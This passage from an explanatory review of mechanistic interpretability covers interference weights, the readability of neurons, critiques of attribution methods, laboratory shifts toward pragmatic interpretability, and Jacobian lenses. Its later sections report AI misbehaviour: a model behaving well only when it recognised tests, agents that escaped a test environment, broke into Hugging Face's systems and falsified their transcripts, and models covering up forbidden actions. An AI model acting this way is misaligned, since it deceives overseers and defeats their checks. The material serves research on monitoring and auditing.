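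Many virtual weights, however, are accidental. A model has far more tokens and features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the token "IN" should make "E" more likely. "IN" writes the vector (2, 1). The unembedding direction for "E" is (1, 0), which gives a virtual weight of 2. The direction for an unrelated token is (0.8, 0.6), which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The unrelated token gets the larger weight even though its connection to "IN" serves no purpose. Researchers call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour interference weights. In an earlier note on a toy model, Olah suggested that global analysis may depend on whether these weights can be ignored.

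In August 2026, Turner and colleagues looked for them in a real but tiny language model with one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths lower the score of "utions".

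Nothing about the size of the weight gives this away, so Turner and colleagues score the weights in two ways:

- **Effectiveness** estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight.
- **Helpfulness** is the average rise in the loss when the weight is ablated. It is negative for a harmful weight.

The formula for effectiveness is

effectiveness = ½ × the average over the data of Varₚ(a)

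where a is the vector of the weight's attributions to the logits, p the model's output probabilities, and Varₚ the variance under those probabilities. For a weight that feeds a single logit, the variance is a²p(1 − p). If a weight adds 0.2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 20%, the score on that example is ½ × 0.04 × 0.16 = 0.0032. If another adds 0.3 to a token with a probability of 0.01%, its score is about 0.0000045. The second weight is larger but about 700 times less effective.

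Attribution is used again here, to filter the weights. It works well on the direct connections from "IN", where the effectiveness of "utions" is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN", and "E" rises to second place behind "T", which is the more common continuation. Filtering isn't always needed, since a feature for Chinese text already has sensible targets among its largest weights. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, filtering isn't enough, because harmful weights remain mixed with helpful ones even after sorting.

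Some weights make sense only in combination. For example, one feature is active on newlines in repetitive code, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions, and the weight from the newline token itself is small. The position weights have little net effect because a second route through attention almost exactly cancels them. The deciding weights are negative and come from other whitespace tokens. Attention indicates that the text is the right kind of code, and these negative weights stop the feature from responding to anything but the newline. They were among the weights identified using effectiveness and helpfulness.

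Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The model's training loss was about 3.3. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the original number, performance suffered badly.

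Better scores are unlikely to fix this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter would leave a great many. Turner and colleagues conclude that the units are the problem, and that the same model might look sparse if described in terms of languages or parts of speech, for example. They expect parameter decomposition to face interference too, since its parts also communicate through the residual stream. The scores also take a lot of computation. Estimating effectiveness took about 537 million tokens of text, and the researchers don't expect either measure to scale well to frontier models.

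Using averages over text to decide which weights count also makes the resulting description depend on the data used for filtering, even though the weights are the same for every prompt. The filter would remove a connection that is useless on ordinary text but could matter on an unusual prompt.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers look for better units because they believe neurons are too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief came from a misreading. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the belief while working on image models at OpenAI. According to the essay, researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits without first training a second model to untangle them.

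Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model known for a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Over a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata also saw neurons become coarser as networks got smaller, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

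For language models, the essay gives a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures are, on this account, extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later also to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata advises against treating them as precise.

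The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one dominant role. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and from the description alone a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though this test was easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, using the descriptions to simulate an ablated neuron's strong activations undid 73% of the repairable damage.

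Tigges and colleagues also list attribution tools among their methods. They define a neuron's role by its circuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. Their proposal changes the units of the graph, but they still have to find which connections matter.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) support the case by examining what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent related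 concepts, so the fact is readable but spread across them. In *Part 2*, neurons chosen by what they add to the output steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't strictly contradict each other, since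 a researcher can label most neurons and still not know how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it carries over to their unpublished architectures. The same reply recalls that mechanistic interpretability set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations outside the training data.

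The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns sparsity. It took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without a router).

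Some of the sparsity in the companion paper comes from leaving one expert, which processes every token, out of the ablation. With that expert included, the paper's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%. These results don't test whether the neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% claim. They do bear on how far readability would simplify circuit finding, because even if all of those 286,000 neurons had clear labels, a researcher would still need a way to choose which to look at first.

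## The dispute over whether attribution has been superseded

Attribution scores are the usual way to choose which parts of a model to examine, but some researchers regard attribution as an older approach that mechanistic methods have replaced. They may mean any of three claims:

- **Explanation:** scores for pixels or words don't explain a model's decisions, and work on the model's internals does.
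- **Search:** circuit researchers no longer need attribution scores for heads, edges or features, because they have better ways to find the important ones.
- **Priority:** finding circuits, by any method, matters less than other work on a model's internals.

Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others. For example, a proof that pixel scores mislead people doesn't help a circuit researcher find the important heads in GPT-2 small.

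### The case against scoring inputs

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that an attribution method scores highest. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working back, and recomputed the maps. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the trained network learned should change. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, produced almost the same maps as before, much as an edge detector would. The maps from plain gradients did change, so that method passed the test.

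Methods that multiply the gradient by the input were a harder case, because the product keeps the outline of the image even when the gradient is noise. Attribution patching similarly multiplies a gradient by the change in an activation, so if the later layers were random, the components whose activations change most would still tend to score high. But replacing those components' activations would also tend to change the random network's output most, so the scores could accurately reflect their effects. Researchers can check this by patching, whereas people often judged saliency maps by eye.

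Bilodeau and colleagues published a more general objection in 2024. Their theorems cover methods that, like integrated gradients, are both complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the two models' scores. For models as flexible as neural networks, such a method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves when an input changes.

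A case with one input shows why. Take two models,

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. Increasing x slightly raises f and lowers g, and the score gives no hint of the difference.

Circuit finders ask the narrower question of how a specific patch changes the output. If x is a component's activation and patching moves it from 0 to 1, the indirect effect is exactly 1 in both models, so the score is correct. The objection applies when a researcher uses the score to predict the model's behavior on other prompts or at other activation values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly to solve it, an approach close to activation patching.

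Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that input attribution would be of little use even if it were accurate, because it only shows which parts of a particular input a model responds to. He says people could learn as much by testing the model on a set of examples, and that neither approach shows much about how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on image networks with a planted trigger, a patch that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. They measured how far each method's attribution map was from a perfect map of the trigger. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except a decade-old one by Zeiler and Fergus almost always did worse than a blank map. Casper accepts that a map can be useful without beating the blank one, since it need not cover the whole trigger, but points out that a map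 highlighting a single correct pixel would beat it. Casper knows of one case in which researchers learned something new from input attribution. Scores for words helped people write inputs that fooled a text classifier, though this took a lot of human effort.

Part of this criticism also applies to circuits. A head's score on a set of IOI prompts is weak evidence of what the head does on other inputs. But test examples can't replace the score, because we can't tell from them which heads produced the answers.

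### Explanations of random networks

Rejecting every method that fails Adebayo and colleagues' test would rule out most of mechanistic interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports that probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analyses tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance level, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

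The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model from 2018, after randomizing all its weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with positive or negative sentiment. They found some, although this network had learned nothing about sentiment. Each correlation is weak, and a standard correction for multiple tests should remove them.

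A second result, harder to dismiss, came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. The researchers trained one to predict sentiment, and it did better than chance. Random layers still pass on some information about which words a sentence contains, so a probe can learn that certain words are common in positive reviews. Its success shows only that sentiment can be decoded from the activations, not that the network computes it. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help, because the probe's success is real. The researcher has to compare the result with the same analysis of a random network.

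*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit one network:

- **Underspecification** mainly affects probes, input attribution and sparse autoencoders. The data don't determine the explanation. For example, researchers have constructed images on which a network's prediction stays the same while the saliency map changes into almost anything they choose. A stricter limit on which explanations count can help.
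- **Overdetermination** mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery. The network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, as with the Name Mover Heads and their backups. Here, researchers need more targeted interventions.

The move from input attribution to interventions on internals therefore replaced one source of ambiguity with another. Interventions rule out some errors, since a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, while an ablation measures what happens when that information is removed. But the failure of saliency maps on random networks can't by itself show that circuits are the better explanation.

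Circuit researchers could run the same control by applying a finder such as EAP-IG to a model with the same architecture and random weights, then comparing the results. They could also randomise just one block of the model, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Faithfulness would be a poor basis for comparison, because a random network still gives "Mary" and "John" slightly different logits, and a subgraph might reproduce that small difference closely. Researchers would learn more by checking whether the trained model's circuit is much smaller, or works on new prompts when the random model's circuit does not. According to the paper, the statistical tests by Shi and colleagues come closest to this practice.

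### What counts as mechanistic

The claim that researchers no longer need attribution to search for circuits depends partly on what "attribution" means. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and list "input attribution and saliency methods" as a separate category. Someone who reads "attribution" as short for input attribution could conclude that mechanistic work does not include it.

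Zhang and colleagues use "attribution" more broadly. They call component attribution a key branch of mechanistic interpretability, sort its methods by technique, and place them alongside methods that score inputs and training examples. The table gives some of their examples.

| Technique | Scores for inputs | Scores for training examples | Scores for components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing, path patching, ACDC |
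| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Take a gradient | Gradient × input | GradDot | Attribution patching, EAP |
| Take second derivatives | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | None listed |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

By this definition, activation patching and ACDC are also attribution methods, so replacing gradient estimates with real patching would only replace one attribution method with another.

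The two positions hardly conflict. Barez and colleagues distinguish mechanistic methods from methods that score inputs, but not from methods that score components, and their survey covers both circuit discovery and methods that attribute behaviour to training data. They also note that disputes over whether attention weights explain a model echo earlier ones over saliency maps. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that a pixel score reveals a mechanism. Both groups would agree that EAP, unlike a saliency map, scores a model's internal parts.

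The comparison is useful because the same problems recur in each column. If a training set contains an example twice, deleting one copy changes very little, so leave-one-out scores can miss the importance of both copies. Ablating one of two redundant heads fails in the same way. One remedy in all three columns is the Shapley value, which averages an item's effect over every combination of other items that could already be present. For the redundant heads with m = min(1, h₁ + h₂), adding the first head raises m by 1 if the second is absent and by 0 if it is present. The average gives each head ½, as integrated gradients did. The drawback is again the number of combinations, so researchers have to approximate the average.

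The missing entry in the table also points to work that circuit researchers could borrow. Attribution methods for inputs and training data already used second derivatives, which measure how two items interact. Tan and colleagues later took a step in this direction with a formula for the interaction between two edges.

Zhang and colleagues draw on earlier work that explains why attribution methods disagree. Eight well-known methods for scoring inputs, including integrated gradients and LIME, fit a simple model to the network near a chosen input. They differ in which nearby points they use and how they measure the error. Two methods can therefore give different scores even when both are calculated correctly. EAP-IG and RelP may disagree partly for a similar reason.

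Apart from terminology, researchers disagree about whether to rank a model's components by their separate effects. ACDC's smaller circuits and the success of mask learning are reasons not to rely on such a ranking alone. But Edge Pruning, Khadka's learned policy and Goodfire's work on neurons still use attribution or closely related gradients. These methods change how researchers use attribution scores more than they remove the need for them.

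### What an effect reveals about a mechanism

Philosophers of science and neuroscientists have long asked how to infer a mechanism from an intervention's effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply their answers to neural networks. They distinguish causal relevance (changing a part changes the behaviour) from causal role (the operation the part performs). Attribution patching and activation patching both concern causal relevance.

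They illustrate the gap with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops the birds singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, they stop for a while and later recover the ability. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts downstream circuits, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own role in singing. Ablating an attention head can instead understate the head's role, when later heads compensate within the same run. In both cases, the measured effect depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

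To identify a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation it is supposed to perform and deriving predictions that a rival account would not make. For example, if a head copies names, patching its input from another sentence should make it promote that sentence's name and should mostly leave the model's other predictions unchanged when they involve no names. A researcher could not predict either result from a large attribution score alone.

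Even when every part has a role, how the parts depend on each other may be unclear. In one experiment on mice, neurons in both halves of the brain were active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each side could maintain the plan alone and restore the other, which silencing either side alone would not have revealed. Conditional co-ablation applies the same reasoning to backup heads.

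Hu and colleagues also suggest that the circuit may be the wrong level to look for stability. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training, tasks and model sizes, although different components carried it out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar pattern within single models. If the pattern is common, a list of high-scoring edges describes one implementation, and researchers would have to compare several implementations before claiming to know the algorithm.

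Joshi and colleagues make a related argument with a scale of three kinds of claim, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

1. **Association:** activations at a layer predict whether the model will refuse. Refusal is then decodable there, but the layer may not cause it.
2. **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. This doesn't establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new attacks.
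3. **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse. This holds for that run and doesn't automatically extend to others.

Some researchers argue that the evidence from circuit discovery is that ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the prompts tested. But researchers often write as if the circuit were the only place where the behaviour arises. An attribution score is even less direct evidence, because it estimates the result of an intervention that nobody has performed.

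The scale may make some individual claims sound harder to establish than they are. Unlike a historian or a doctor, a researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt, with and without a patch, and see exactly what the patch changes. Claims are harder to establish when they concern a human concept, such as honesty, or prompts outside the test set, because a patch never changes only the concept and nobody can run every prompt.

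### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The claim that circuit finding has lost priority is the best supported, because two leading laboratories have announced a change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 1 December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains that it has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and now works directly on problems it considers important for the safety of advanced AI. Several team members had developed methods for finding circuits. Nanda introduced attribution patching, Conmy led the work on ACDC, and Kramár led the work on AtP\*.

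The team's first reason is that AI has changed, so researchers can now study worrying behaviour in real models. Its second is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Circuit finding has difficulty with these behaviours because a long task in which a model searches files and runs programs has no natural corrupted version to compare it with, and no single token contains the outcome.

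The other reason is disappointment with the field's progress. The team sees useful partial results but thinks the field is still far from near-complete reverse engineering. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), measuring success by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features. Reconstruction improved, but the researchers didn't know how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

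This criticism applies to circuit benchmarks as well. A method can improve its CMD from 0.03 to 0.02 without anyone knowing what the better circuit can be used for. The team wants researchers to choose a "proxy task", which has a measurable outcome and stands in for the real goal. The SHIFT experiment by Marks and colleagues, which reduced a classifier's reliance on gender, meets this standard.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in activation space that represented this awareness, without first having to find the circuit behind it. When they subtracted the direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic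 Interpretability*, a talk on the change, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue for tying research to such tasks, since simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when these fail. Attribution isn't among the examples, but the rule doesn't exclude it. The team has given up ambitious reverse engineering as its own goal, but says explicitly that it doesn't consider such work useless or want it to stop.

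Critics object to the reasoning more than to the choice of tools. In a comment on the post, one reader argues that asking in advance how research will have an impact steers people away from major discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have passed such a test. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric, and that the pragmatic approach blurs the two. Joshi and colleagues are more accommodating, arguing that causal analysis can help predict when success on a proxy task will carry over to other situations, which the success itself doesn't guarantee. Steering, for example, revealed hidden misbehaviour in one set of tests, but without an account of why it worked, researchers have to check again on the next model.

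### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now focuses on work that could affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

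Lindsey cites two developments that make the change urgent. First, models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what matters. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

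Henry describes an investigation into a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' writing. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these records, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small successful falsifications. The investigators could not query the main model, and neither they nor OpenAI reported any analysis of its activations. The case shows a demand for reading a model's internals, but it can't show whether circuit analysis would have met it.

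Some tools Anthropic now uses for such questions don't involve attribution. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An auditor can read such a description directly, while an attribution graph needs pruning, grouping and interpretation. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

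Root-cause analysis is a more natural use for attribution, as in Anthropic's study of wrong answers under harm pressure. The reasons for the new priorities don't count against that kind of work, though explaining a whole model by collecting such accounts one by one is no longer a priority.

Other organisations still want detailed explanations. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to study neurons and circuits at scale. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Barez and colleagues list six current orientations, including pragmatic interpretability and "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding.

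### The Jacobian lens and its successors

Gradient methods also have a new use in the work that is replacing circuit finding as the laboratories' top priority. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into output that people can partly understand, usually a distribution over tokens. The original logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works less well in early layers, where much of the computation is still to come.

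In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method uses derivatives to estimate how an activation would influence what the model says. They used it to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. They argue that these concepts form a small, privileged part of the model's activity that it can report on and use flexibly in reasoning.

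The lens averages Jacobians over a large number of token positions. In simplified form, ignoring normalisation, the score of a token is

score = (activation) · (average gradient of the token's logit with respect to the activation)

Suppose a layer's activation is (3, 1) on the current prompt. The gradient of the logit for "spider" was (2, 0) at one position in the sample and (0, 2) at another, so the average is (1, 1). The lens score for "spider" is then 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. If "spider" scores higher than other tokens, a researcher takes this as a sign that the model represents the concept at this point.

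Attribution patching and the J-lens use similar dot products. Attribution patching estimates how much a component affects one particular answer, while the J-lens estimates what an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts. Averaging over contexts lets the J-lens interpret a single activation without a corrupted prompt, but it doesn't show which heads produced the activation or which ones use it on a given prompt.

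Some positions have very noisy gradients, and a single one can hide the concept. If a third position in the example had a gradient of (−11, 1), the average would become (−3, 1) and the score would fall from 4 to −8.

Two later versions address errors of this kind. The R-lens computes the Jacobians with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method whose rules RelP borrows, in order to make the lens more faithful in early layers. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented in Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, keeps this change and adds three steps:

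1. Sort the activations at each layer into clusters, and compute a separate average Jacobian for each cluster.
2. Combine these with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readings.
3. Remove tokens that appear in the readings for spurious reasons.

In the example, the noisy position might fall into its own cluster and receive a weight of zero, which would restore the score of 4. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

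The lenses already help with safety work. Shone and Dunlap use J-lens readings to describe what a neuron adds to a model's output, along with the passages that activate it most. Neurons chosen this way helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. They also helped explain why most tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide that knowledge instead of removing it.
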